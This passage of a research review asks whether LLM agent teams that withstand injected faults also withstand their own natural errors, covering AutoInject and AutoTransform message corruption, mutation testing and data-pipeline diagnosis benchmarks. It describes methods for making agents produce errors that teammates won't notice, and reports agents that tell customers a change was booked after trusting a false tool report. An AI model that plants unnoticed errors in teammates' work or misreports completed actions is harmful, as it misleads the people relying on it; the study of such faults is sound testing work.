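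Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they came from different companies' tools. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 158 pairs of programs from different coding tools, and 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake, which many agents made, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

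Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the total. Without it, the average for one program is about 173, so much of the benefit comes from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members made the same mistake.

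These coding agents worked separately. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) lists shared pretraining, anchoring on the prompt, and interaction between agents as further causes of shared errors in a team. Agents may use the same model, follow the same faulty instruction, or adopt another agent's error.

### A shared model

Running several agents on one model gives very little protection against that model's mistakes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, and three of those judgements included random variation in the model's output.

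Li and Hai assume that each judge forms a hidden score and approves an item if the score passes a threshold. They then estimate the correlation between two judges' hidden scores, which they call the latent correlation. Between repeated samples from one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A vote among three such samples was barely better than a single sample.

The latent correlation between open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. This is not directly comparable with the 0.5 in the voting example. For judges that are wrong 20% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between their errors. By Li and Hai's formula, a majority vote among an unlimited number of such judges would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

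Agreement between samples is weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tests agreement as a confidence signal, using 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

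Agreement predicted correctness to some extent in all of Ding's comparisons, but it was least useful for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models. The students wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tried GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer. The wording of one prompt can't explain that, but often only two or three students had tried the question with GPT-4.1, and Ding suspects that some of the answer keys are wrong.

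Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14. They chose the same wrong option on ten of these, about twice as often as their general preferences for particular options would predict. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on six of 12 questions, which could be chance. The samples are small, but the results agree with those from Kim and colleagues' much larger samples.

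Mixing models from different families may reduce shared mistakes less than one would hope. In the 30-agent teams of *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), pairwise agreement was 0.88 within a model family and 0.83 between families. Those figures include agreement on right answers, so they are only weak evidence about shared errors.

An error injected into one agent doesn't reproduce this source of correlation. If one model plays both the coder and the tester in the rental team, the tester may approve `end - start` because it misreads the charging rule the same way the coder did. AutoInject can put that line into the coder's message, but it does so whether or not the tester is likely to make the same mistake. AutoTransform has the same limitation.

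Li and Hai's tasks come closer to testing whether agents make mistakes independently. Every judge saw the same maths solutions, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error, and the same programs, 44% of which contained a planted bug. This design can show whether two judges overlook the same error, but not whether they would both have made it.

### A shared faulty instruction

Agents can also make mistakes together because they all read the same bad instruction, as when the rental planner sends an incomplete plan to both the coder and the tester. There is less direct evidence for this source of shared mistakes.

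Ron and colleagues trace a few of the failures they observed to an ambiguous specification that allows two ways of calculating an angle. These are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results under the specification's rule for comparing numbers. Several programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one method while the reference program used the other. Because the same model wrote those programs, it's hard to tell how much of the shared error came from the specification and how much from the model. It is also debatable whether the specification was at fault. Knight and Leveson, who had cleaned it up after an earlier experiment, blamed their students' angle errors on a poor understanding of numerical analysis.

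Ding ran a cleaner experiment that kept the model the same and changed what all the agents read, by shuffling the order of the answer options in 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer was correct on 50% of questions in the original order and 29% after shuffling. The model chose the same content under all three orders on only 35% of questions. The accuracy figures are uncertain with so few questions, and the order of the options is not an instruction. But the experiment shows how one incidental feature of a shared prompt can push most of a model's samples towards the same answer.

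In a team with a planner, such an error could spread through every task the planner delegates. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* predicts this spread and predicts that later checks will not catch the error.

MAS-FIRE's vague and contradictory tasks reproduce this source of shared mistakes, but most other designs exclude it. AutoInject and AutoTransform usually alter one worker and leave the planner's instructions intact. Aegis often makes most of a team faulty at once, but its injection plans assign errors to each agent separately, so two faulty agents need not share a misunderstanding.

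### An error that teammates adopt

Agents that start with different answers can also talk each other into the same mistake. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Convinced Whom?* by having three copies of one model answer a question and then debate it for three rounds. In a control condition, the agents reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing each other's. Both conditions used the same model and questions, so the difference in results comes from the messages the agents exchanged.

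With each of the three small models that Batra and colleagues tested, debate made the agents unanimously wrong more often than the control did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. But overall accuracy rose by about one point over a simple vote on the initial answers for two of the models, and showed no clear change for the third.

In a longer experiment with twelve rounds, they calculated how many independent voters the three agents were worth:

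$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. Three independent agents count as three voters, and three agents that are always right or wrong together count as one. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after the debate, which implies a correlation of at least 0.9. The control agents counted as 1.70 to 2.10 voters, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.4.

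Agents often adopt a teammate's answer before writing any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues took agents that were about to change their answers and forced them to answer immediately after reading their teammates' messages. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65% already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 22% in the control. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, at 52% and 35%. The argument such an agent then writes can look like an independent check in the trace when it is mostly a justification of an answer the agent had already adopted.

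Agents' mistakes can be correlated because one agent adopts another's error, and injection reproduces this source of correlation best. Any protocol that sends a plausible wrong message to a teammate, such as AutoInject, AutoTransform or MAS-FIRE's reasoning faults, gives that teammate an error to adopt. Timeouts and empty responses do not, because they contain no wrong answer. ReliabilityBench tests agents alone, so adoption cannot occur.

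Even so, an injected error may spread less easily than a natural one. When Batra and colleagues' agents split 2–1 at first but ended up agreeing, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, and most of their unanimous mistakes arose this way. Corrupting one of three otherwise correct agents creates a wrong minority, whose answer the team is much less likely to adopt.

An agent may not defend an error that was injected into its message. Batra and colleagues found that an agent gives a piece of text more weight when the prompt labels it as the agent's own earlier answer rather than a teammate's. An agent that makes a natural error sees it in the next round as its own earlier answer. After AutoInject changes a message in transit, the agent that wrote it may still have the correct version in its context, and could argue against the error its teammates received.

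## What did software testing find when it compared artificial faults with real bugs?

Tests that catch small artificial faults also tend to catch real bugs, even though the faults and the bugs often look quite different. But the link is weaker than some of the best-known studies suggested, and the evidence comes from conventional programs rather than agent teams.

### Mutation testing on three lines of code

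Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are by planting small faults in the program and counting how many of them the tests catch. The lecture notes *Lecture 2* illustrate it with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
if (a < b)
    return a;
return b;
```

Each altered copy of the program is called a mutant, and the rule that produces it is called a mutation operator. Suppose the only test checks that the function returns 1 when `a` is 1 and `b` is 2.

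- Changing `a < b` to `a > b` makes the function return 2, so the test catches this mutant.
- Deleting the first two lines leaves a function that always returns `b`. The test catches this too, but a test with `a` as 2 and `b` as 1 would miss it, because `b` is then the right answer.
- Changing `a < b` to `a <= b` makes no difference, since either number is correct when the two are equal. No test can catch this mutant.

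The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch. Ideally, researchers leave out mutants that no test could catch, but they cannot always identify them.

Catching these tiny faults matters only because of the coupling effect, the idea that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will probably catch more complex ones. The mutants don't have to look like real bugs for this to work, and they often don't. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, tried to recreate 397 real Java bugs by applying chains of mutations to the corrected code. They found that common mutation operators could not do this reliably, mainly because real bugs often involve extra method calls or whole blocks of code.

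The code alone may not show whether a change adds a bug or removes one. Kim, Park and Yoo (2023) found in *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* that 44% of the bug fixes in a set of JavaScript projects followed a pattern that also appeared among bug-introducing changes.

### Similar averages in one program

An early comparison looked encouraging. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) used Space, a 5,905-line European Space Agency program with 38 known bugs. They ran 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each on the buggy versions and on a tenth of the mutants, which are copies of the program with artificial faults. The median detection rate was 75% for mutants and 76% for real bugs.

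Faults that engineers wrote by hand matched the mutants less well. Andrews and colleagues had only handwritten faults for their seven other programs, and the test suites caught between 6 and 34 percentage points fewer of these than of the mutants. The engineers had tried to write realistic faults, but the researchers who first collected them had discarded about 38% for being too easy to catch. AutoTransform makes a similar selection by requesting mistakes that teammates won't notice.

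Similar averages don't show that one detection rate predicts the other. The averages could match even if the suites that caught the most mutants were no better than the rest at catching real bugs. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) report in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* that other researchers found only a weak correlation when they repeated the comparison on Space with a different mutation tool.

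### Which bugs do mutants miss?

Just and colleagues used many more bugs, 357 from five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they had the faulty code, the developers' fix and at least one test that exposed the bug. They planted about 230,000 mutants in the fixed versions and checked whether the bug-exposing test also caught mutants that the existing tests had missed. If it did, they counted the bug as coupled to those mutants. They found this coupling for 73% of the bugs.

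Under this definition, a test that exposes the bug also catches a mutant, but the reverse may not hold. A developer who sees an uncaught mutant might write a test that catches it and still misses the bug.

Some of the coupling also comes from tests reaching new code, where they are likely to catch mutants whatever the bug is. Of the 222 bug-exposing tests that reached new code, 94% caught additional mutants, with an average of 28 per test. Of the 258 that didn't, 59% caught additional mutants, with an average of 2 per test.

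Just and colleagues examined the 95 uncoupled bugs by hand. A stronger or additional operator, such as one that swaps two arguments, would help with 32 of them. The other 63, about 17% of all the bugs, have no obvious artificial counterpart. In 37 of these, the programmer used a wrong algorithm. A few others involved the limits of computer arithmetic, like the angle errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment. One program checked whether `u * v` was zero instead of checking `u` and `v` separately, which fails when the product of two tiny numbers rounds to zero.

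In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) found nearly the same coupling rate in Google's code. They studied 1,502 high-priority bugs, mostly in C++ and Java, and generated almost 400,000 mutants in the lines that the fixes affected. For 70% of the bugs, they found at least one coupled mutant. Of the 50 uncoupled bugs they sampled, 23 had no suitable mutation operator. They conclude that mutation testing can help show whether a program implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is the right one.

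These high rates depend on planting many faults. In *IBIR*, with only 100 injected faults, conventional mutants coupled with the real bug in less than 1% of cases, compared with 36% for faults based on the bug report. Knowledge of the project helps too. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2016) added operators that swap in names and values from the same project. Together with the conventional operators, these covered 80% of 253 real bugs, but they generated about four times as many mutants as the conventional set.

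An experiment on an agent team will usually be closer to the case with 100 faults, because each injection needs at least one run of the whole team. A dozen fault types are unlikely to reach 70% coupling.

### The effect of test-suite size

Just and colleagues controlled for code coverage and found that, for 182 of the 194 real bugs they could analyse this way, the automatically generated test suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it. They did not control for the number of tests, and a large suite catches more mutants and more real bugs than a small one simply because it contains more tests.

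*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 231 bugs from the same Java collection and 68 from C programs. The correlation between a test suite's mutation score and whether it caught the bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 across suites of different sizes, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 among suites of the same size.

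Part of this drop may be a statistical side effect, because random suites of equal size probably have similar mutation scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the top tenth of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. The top suites were significantly better at catching 138 of the 231 Java bugs and 59 of the 68 C bugs. For those bugs, the chance of detection was higher by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. So mutants can help developers improve a test suite, even though the mutation score is a poor estimate of how many real bugs the suite will catch.

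The score is poor largely because most mutants behave little like any particular bug. Papadakis and colleagues used the Ochiai coefficient to compare the tests that failed because of each mutant with those that failed because of each bug. Only about 1% of the mutants scored above 0.5, but for about half of the bugs the most similar mutant scored at least 0.9.

Google avoids the problem by showing developers individual uncaught mutants instead of a score. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it, and the fewer new mutants in that file escaped the existing tests.

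Agent research faces a similar problem. A stronger underlying model may do better both on tasks with injected faults and on ordinary tasks. Scores on the two could then correlate strongly across teams that use different models, even if the injected faults had nothing in common with the natural errors.

### Faults that would survive testing

Dependability researchers, by contrast, inject software faults to learn whether the rest of a system copes when one component contains a bug, so they need faults like those that remain in released software after testing. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) traces one approach back to Durães and Madeira's 2006 study of field defects. Durães and Madeira's technique, G-SWFIT, injects types of fault that occur in real software, such as omitted calls, wrong parameters and missing control flow.

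Injected faults can be unrealistic even when their types are realistic. In *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (2010), Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues used G-SWFIT to inject over 40,000 faults into a database system and ran a real test suite 2 million times. They concluded that testing would realistically have caught 15% of the faults. A later study of three systems, *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013), covers more than 3.8 million experiments and reports a share as high as 72%, as does Natella's thesis.

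The same caution applies to Aegis, which takes its error types from MAST. A realistic list of types doesn't make the injected errors as hard to notice as the ones a team overlooks on its own.

### Rule-based and model-written faults in OpenStack

A language model can fit a fault to the surrounding code better than a fixed rule can, but that fault is not necessarily harder to notice. De Rosa and colleagues fine-tuned two models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, on 5,007 real bugs that had survived into released Python software, then compared them with a rule-based injector called ProFIPy.

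Each injector altered one function at a time in OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services. After each change, De Rosa and colleagues ran the same routine, which creates a virtual machine, attaches a storage volume, writes data to it, reads the data back, restarts the machine and deletes everything. They checked for error messages and whether the volume and the machine worked.

The campaign had 122 trials, but the fairest comparison covers the 37 functions that all three injectors altered. Of these, 20 belong to Nova, the part of OpenStack that manages virtual machines, and 17 to Cinder, which manages storage.

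| Outcome | ProFIPy | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered code ran (of 37) | 34 | 36 | 37 |
| Any observable failure (of 37) | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| Nova crashed at start-up (of 20) | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Nova failed silently (of 20) | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The overall failure rates are similar, but the kinds of failure differ. In a silent failure, OpenStack reports success although the result is unusable, such as a volume that looks attached but does not work. De Rosa and colleagues attribute the difference to ProFIPy usually changing a single expression or statement, so the program keeps running with a wrong value. The models often rewrote more of the function, which was more likely to stop the service.

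The fault's location also mattered. The two models' faults produced the same kind of failure in only 55% of the shared Nova functions and 71% of the shared Cinder functions. But their effects spread equally far in 80% of the Nova functions and 88% of the Cinder functions, which suggests that the surrounding system largely determines the spread.

These numbers are small, and without a comparison with real OpenStack bugs they can't show which injector is more realistic. But a fault that crashes a service at start-up is a poor imitation of a bug that survives testing, because almost any test would catch the crash. Training the models on bugs that had escaped testing apparently wasn't enough to make their faults escape it too. This is a reason for caution about AutoInject, MAS-FIRE and Aegis, which also use language models to write errors. Failure rates alone would not have shown the difference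 between the injectors in OpenStack.

### What carries over to agent teams?

The coupling studies support the idea that an injected fault can be useful even if no agent would make it. In the rental team, deleting half the plan is artificial, but it tests whether the tester checks the work against the firm's original request. It is much less certain that such faults generally reveal how a team handles its own errors, because agents don't check work the way software tests do.

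A software test normally gives the same verdict every time. Just and colleagues made sure of this for their generated tests by removing unreliable ones until each suite had passed five times in a row. An agent might object to `end - start` in seven runs out of ten, so coupling in a team has to be a relationship between probabilities, and these are expensive to measure. To tell a tester that catches a fault 70% of the time from one that catches it 80% of the time, an experimenter needs about 290 runs with each. (This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

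A mutant also stays in place while the tests run, so mutation testing measures only detection. In an agent team, the coder may repair the fault after the first complaint, or break something else while trying. A model that detects an error may still fail to repair it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with single models, Qwen2.5 recognized most natural errors but repaired fewer than half.

The result of a software test also doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. The test runs the function and compares its output with the expected value, so `end - start` fails in the same way with or without a comment claiming that the formula counts both days. An agent reads the comment and may believe it, as some of Huang and colleagues' agents did when a comment stated that a bug had been corrected. Two faults can therefore give the same test result but have very different effects on a team.

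The most important difference is probably who decides what the right answer is. Just and colleagues kept only tests that passed on the corrected program. A tester agent has to work out the right answer, perhaps from the same faulty plan as the coder or with the same model. This is why the rental team can catch `end - start` when an experimenter injects it, yet miss the same line when the coder writes it from a plan that omits the charging rule.

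## Does robustness to injected faults predict robustness to natural errors?

There is no good evidence yet that robustness to injected faults predicts robustness to natural errors in agent teams. Evidence from related experiments depends on what one wants to predict. So far, defences that work against injected faults seem to carry over poorly to natural errors. Recovery rates seem to carry over hardly at all, so a team that recovers from 80% of injected faults may recover from a very different share of its natural errors. Rankings of single models may carry over fairly well, meaning that the models that are best at diagnosing injected faults may also be best at diagnosing natural ones.

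### Two defences against faulty agents

Huang and colleagues designed two defences, each of which reverses one of their injection methods. Challenger, like AutoTransform, changes the agents' role descriptions, but it tells them to question the work they receive instead of to make mistakes. Inspector is an extra agent that, like AutoInject, intercepts messages between agents, but it looks for errors and corrects them instead of inserting them. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval programming problems that two teams running on GPT-3.5 solved with each defence.

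| Team | Injected errors | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration | None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Self-collaboration | AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Self-collaboration | AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Camel | None | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Camel | AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
| Camel | AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

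In Self-collaboration, the two defences together recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to AutoTransform and 93% of the performance lost to AutoInject. In Camel they recovered only 55% and 59%, although Huang and colleagues say that their defences restore nearly all of the lost performance. Which single defence works better also depends on the team. Against AutoInject, for example, Challenger did better in Self-collaboration and Inspector in Camel.

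The rows without injected errors show how the defences handle natural ones. Before the defences are added, Self-collaboration fails 23.8% of the problems and Camel fails 37.8%, so there were plenty of natural errors to correct. Together, the two defences raised Self-collaboration's score by 0.6 points, or one more problem out of 164, and Camel's by 1.6 points, or two or three more. On net, they fixed about 3% of Self-collaboration's natural failures and 4% of Camel's.

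These are net figures, so the defences may have repaired more failures than they show while breaking some correct programs. Challenger alone lowered Self-collaboration's score from 76.2% to 74.6%, perhaps because agents questioned correct code. But a developer cares about the net effect, which was close to zero on ordinary runs.

One of Huang and colleagues' examples has a natural error and an injected one in the same function. Camel had written a Fibonacci program that wrongly returned 0 for the first number, and AutoInject added a faulty line just below that mistake. The second agent pointed out only the injected error. The first agent then happened to fix both, so the injection improved the final program.

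Camel's conversations suggest that this may be common. Without injected errors, programs that failed their tests took an average of 9.79 rounds of conversation and programs that passed took 9.31, so the agents apparently noticed little difference. With AutoInject, failing programs took 11.57 rounds and passing ones took 8.89, as you would expect if the agents saw that something was wrong and kept trying to fix it. However, AutoInject also corrupts the repaired code, which could prolong the conversation too.

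### Were the remaining problems too hard?

A defender of fault injection could call this comparison unfair. When AutoInject breaks a program that the team would otherwise have got right, GPT-3.5 can clearly write the correct version. But GPT-3.5 cannot solve some of the problems that a team fails without interference, however carefully it checks its work. Even an excellent defence would then repair most injected errors and few natural ones.

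This is a good objection, and it may explain most of the result for Self-collaboration, which solved more problems than any other team that Huang and colleagues tested with GPT-3.5. It is less convincing for Camel. Self-collaboration solved 125 of the 164 problems and Camel solved 102, so the same model in a different team solved at least 23 of the 62 problems that Camel failed. Self-collaboration has the advantage of running its code through an external compiler, but AgentVerse, the next best team, solved 119 problems, including at least 17 that Camel failed. Challenger and Inspector together helped Camel solve only two or three more problems.

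Some of Camel's remaining failures were therefore probably errors that a better check could have caught. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in single models, which learned to repair artificial errors in simple multiplication much better than natural ones. Lack of ability is a less plausible explanation for failures on such a simple task.

A fairer test would use only problems that the undefended team solves in some runs and fails in others, because failures on those problems cannot be due to a complete lack of ability. Huang and colleagues set the models to produce the most repeatable output possible, so their experiments contain little of this variation between runs.

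### Do the same teams do well with and without injection?

The same experiments allow a rough comparison of how the teams rank on natural and injected errors. All six teams attempted the same programming problems with GPT-3.5, so differences in their scores without injected faults must come mainly from how each team works, including how well it prevents and repairs natural errors. The share of that score a team keeps under AutoInject measures how well it copes with injected errors.

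| Team | Solved without faults | Share of that score kept under AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 62.2% | 86% |
| AgentVerse | 72.6% | 68% |
| Self-collaboration | 76.2% | 54% |
| MetaGPT | 50.0% | 54% |
| SPP | 65.2% | 53% |
| Camel | 62.2% | 47% |

MAD and Camel solved the same share of problems without injected faults, but MAD kept 86% of its score under AutoInject while Camel kept 47%. MAD's second debater protects it when an experimenter corrupts the first. On ordinary runs, the second debater seems to give MAD no advantage over Camel, perhaps because the two debaters often make the same mistake.

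Spearman's rank correlation compares the teams' rankings on two measures. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these six teams it is 0.23. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.9, so it neither supports nor refutes the idea that teams that do better under injection also do better in general.

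A team's score without injected faults is also a crude measure of how it handles natural errors. MAD could make more mistakes than Camel, repair more of them, and still get the same score. Distinguishing a team that makes few errors from one that repairs many requires counting the errors in successful runs as well as failed ones.

### Injected and real faults in data pipelines

Better evidence on rankings comes from tests of single agents that diagnose faults in data systems. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), which appeared in November 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, compared the same models on injected and real faults. The agents in these tests look for faults they didn't cause, so the results concern diagnosis rather than how a team copes with its own errors.

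A data pipeline is a chain of database tables and queries in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. In one example, a company's dashboard reports daily revenue of $124 million instead of the correct $127 million because a table several steps earlier supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The agent sees only the wrong figure and has to find the table responsible. It can inspect tables, read logs, run queries and trace which step depends on which.

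The experimenters inject a fault by changing a working pipeline, for example by duplicating some records, renaming a column or shifting a date filter by one day. They then run the pipeline again and record the symptom. For the real faults, they searched public reports of database problems for users' faulty queries and built these into pipelines. The mistakes in these queries are natural, but humans made them rather than agents.

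The first comparison used pipelines from the same family of databases, with 258 runs on injected faults and 60 on real ones. The 60 runs covered ten incidents, with each of three models attempting each incident twice. The second comparison used newer models, 40 real incidents and a wider range of pipelines for the injected faults. The table shows how often each model found the cause.

| Comparison | Model | Injected faults | Real faults |
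|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| First | GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| First | GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% (38 of 39) |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% (2 of 40) |
| Second | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0% (0 of 40) |

The models kept the same order in both comparisons, even though the injected and real faults in the first one had no types in common (a total variation distance of 1.0). Nearly all the real faults were queries with the wrong logic that ran without an error message, while the injected ones covered many kinds of structural damage, some of which caused visible errors.

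The matching order is still weak evidence that robustness to injected faults predicts robustness to natural errors. Three models would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. In the second comparison, DeepSeek and Gemini differed by only two successful runs on the real faults, so the only clear result is that GPT-5.6 Sol was best. Kwok and colleagues warn that three models are too few to establish a general ranking.

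More importantly, almost anyone would have predicted that GPT-5 would beat GPT-5-mini and that both would beat the older GPT-4o-mini. An ordinary programming benchmark would probably have given the same order. Fault injection would be worth the trouble only if it predicted something that a measure of general ability does not.

The order was also less stable in a third set of 43 cases, 34 of them in real enterprise pipelines. GPT-5-mini found the cause in 9%, GPT-5 in 7% and GPT-4o-mini in 5%. Adjacent models differ by only one case, which is too little to show that GPT-5-mini is better, but the expected order can disappear when a test is very hard.

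### Why the percentages did not carry over

Accuracy on injected faults was a poor guide to accuracy on real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 68.8% on injected faults to 97.4% on real ones, while DeepSeek fell from 41.4% to 5.0%. Someone choosing between these models using only the injected faults would expect DeepSeek to find about 60% as many causes as GPT-5.6 Sol, but on the real faults it found about 5% as many. Some of this difference may come from the change of databases, since only the first comparison kept the database family the same.

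Accuracy also depends on which faults the experimenters inject. Kwok and colleagues report a stricter score that counts a diagnosis only if it is correct and the agent has inspected at least half of the evidence linking the cause to the symptom. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on this measure for duplicated records and 8% for renamed columns. The same model would therefore score lower on a benchmark with a larger share of renamed columns.

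Even the models' ranking varied with the type of fault. Gemini had the lowest overall accuracy of the seven commercial models that Kwok and colleagues tested, but it had the highest strict score on renamed columns, at 15%. Scores this low are too uncertain to show that Gemini handles renamed columns especially well, but they are a reason not to treat robustness as a single quantity.

Injected faults can also contain clues that natural ones lack. When someone renames a column, a later step may stop with an error that mentions the missing column, and the agent can guess the cause without tracing it. Kwok and colleagues found that 23% of correct diagnoses of faults with visible errors lacked enough evidence by their standard, compared with none of the correct diagnoses of silent faults. When they hid the logs and replaced the symptom description with a generic one, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell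 from 35% to 10%. The real faults were mostly silent, so this shortcut would seldom have helped, which may partly explain DeepSeek's collapse.

### Learning to diagnose from injected errors

Researchers can also test whether injected errors are useful by training a model on them and checking whether it gets better at handling natural ones. Kwok and colleagues describe such an experiment for data pipelines but have not run it. Kong and colleagues did something similar with agent teams. They used Aegis's injected errors to train models to identify which agents in a failed run made mistakes and what kind, then tested the models on a separate part of Aegis and on the natural failures in Who&When.

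For the best of the trained models, a version of Qwen2.5-14B that learned from correctly labelled examples, the F1 scores on a 100-point scale were:

| What the model had to identify | Injected, before | Injected, after | Natural, before | Natural, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty agents | 35.8 | 76.5 | 49.9 | 51.1 |
| The types of error | 20.2 | 27.5 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| The agents with the right types | 5.5 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

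Training more than doubled the score for finding the faulty agent when errors were injected, but raised it by only 1.3 points when they were natural. The score for naming the type of a natural error rose more, from 1.6 to 9.9, but random guessing would score 8.7. Kong and colleagues conclude that their training generalises well to natural failures, though it might be fairer to say that it improves on a very poor starting point.

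The scores for error types are also rough. Who&When describes each mistake in free text, so Kong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash assign each description to one of the 14 MAST modes. Some of the apparent errors could be bad assignments, or mistakes that fit none of the modes.

With longer training, performance on Aegis kept rising, while performance on Who&When peaked after two passes through the training data and then fell. Kong and colleagues think the models began to learn the style of the artificial data. They chose to stop after two passes partly because of the Who&When results, so the final Who&When scores are slightly optimistic.

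Gains on injected errors did not track gains on natural ones in other models either. When Kong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode by rewarding correct answers, its score for identifying faulty agents rose by 1.5 points on the injected errors in Aegis and by 15.2 on the natural ones in Who&When. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its answer in the required format, since its long reasoning initially left no room for one.

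The results for untrained models are much more encouraging. Kong and colleagues tested 12 untrained configurations of language models on both datasets, enough to calculate a rough correlation. Spearman's rank correlation between the injected and natural tests is 0.86 for identifying the faulty agents and 0.73 for identifying the types of error. The correlation for faulty agents is still 0.83 without the four smallest configurations, so the difference between small and large models doesn't fully explain it.

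This is the best available evidence that a ranking can carry over from injected errors to natural ones. But it concerns single models that diagnose failures, and general ability could explain most of the similarity between the rankings. A model that reads long transcripts carefully will do better on both datasets, whether or not the injected errors are realistic.

The correlation also does not hold for models trained on the injected errors. The trained Qwen2.5-14B scored 76.5 for identifying faulty agents on Aegis, compared with 42.0 for the best untrained model, but four untrained models scored higher than it did on Who&When. Similarly, a ranking of agent teams under fault injection might be informative until developers tune their teams against the same faults, and then become misleading.

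### What one score under injection can mean

Two agents can get the same score under fault injection for different reasons, only some of which are relevant to natural errors. The clearest example in the single-agent experiments by He and colleagues (October 2026) is a fault in which an airline's tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. An agent adopts the fault if it treats the change as made, for example by telling the customer that the new flight is booked.

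Agents adopted the fault in 101 of the 141 runs that He and colleagues could evaluate. In 57 of the 101, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation, and in another 27 it saw the reservation only after it had first relied on the false report. The agent saw the reservation before relying on the report in only 17 runs. Most of the 101 runs therefore aren't clear failures to notice a contradiction, because the agent didn't check or checked too late.

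DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the fault in every run. DeepSeek did not look at the reservation again in any of its 30 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra looked again in 22 of its 25 runs, but in 20 of those it had already relied on the false report. Both would get a robustness score of zero, although simply reordering the steps might help GPT-5.6 Terra but not DeepSeek. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault only once.

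GPT-5.6 Luna's habit of checking the reservation should also protect it against some natural errors, such as forgetting to submit a change. Checking would not help if the agent had misunderstood which flight the customer wanted, because the reservation would match the misunderstanding. The injected fault tests whether an agent compares a tool's report with the record, so robustness to it should predict robustness to natural errors that this comparison can reveal. There is no obvious reason for it to predict robustness to other natural errors.

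The score can also change when the agent and the fault stay the same. He et al. removed an interface cue that had encouraged agents to read the reservation back. Agents then read it back in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and adopted the fault in all 115, up from 76. Removing the cue therefore reduced robustness to this fault, measured as the share of runs in which agents did not adopt it, from 34% to zero.

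Agents adopted other types of fault at different rates again, even when the contrary evidence arrived with the false information. When He and colleagues changed a trip's return date to one before the outward flight, agents adopted the impossible date in all 149 runs. When they changed a booking's payment type, agents adopted the false value in 89 of 150 runs. An average over these faults would depend mostly on how many of each type the experimenters included.

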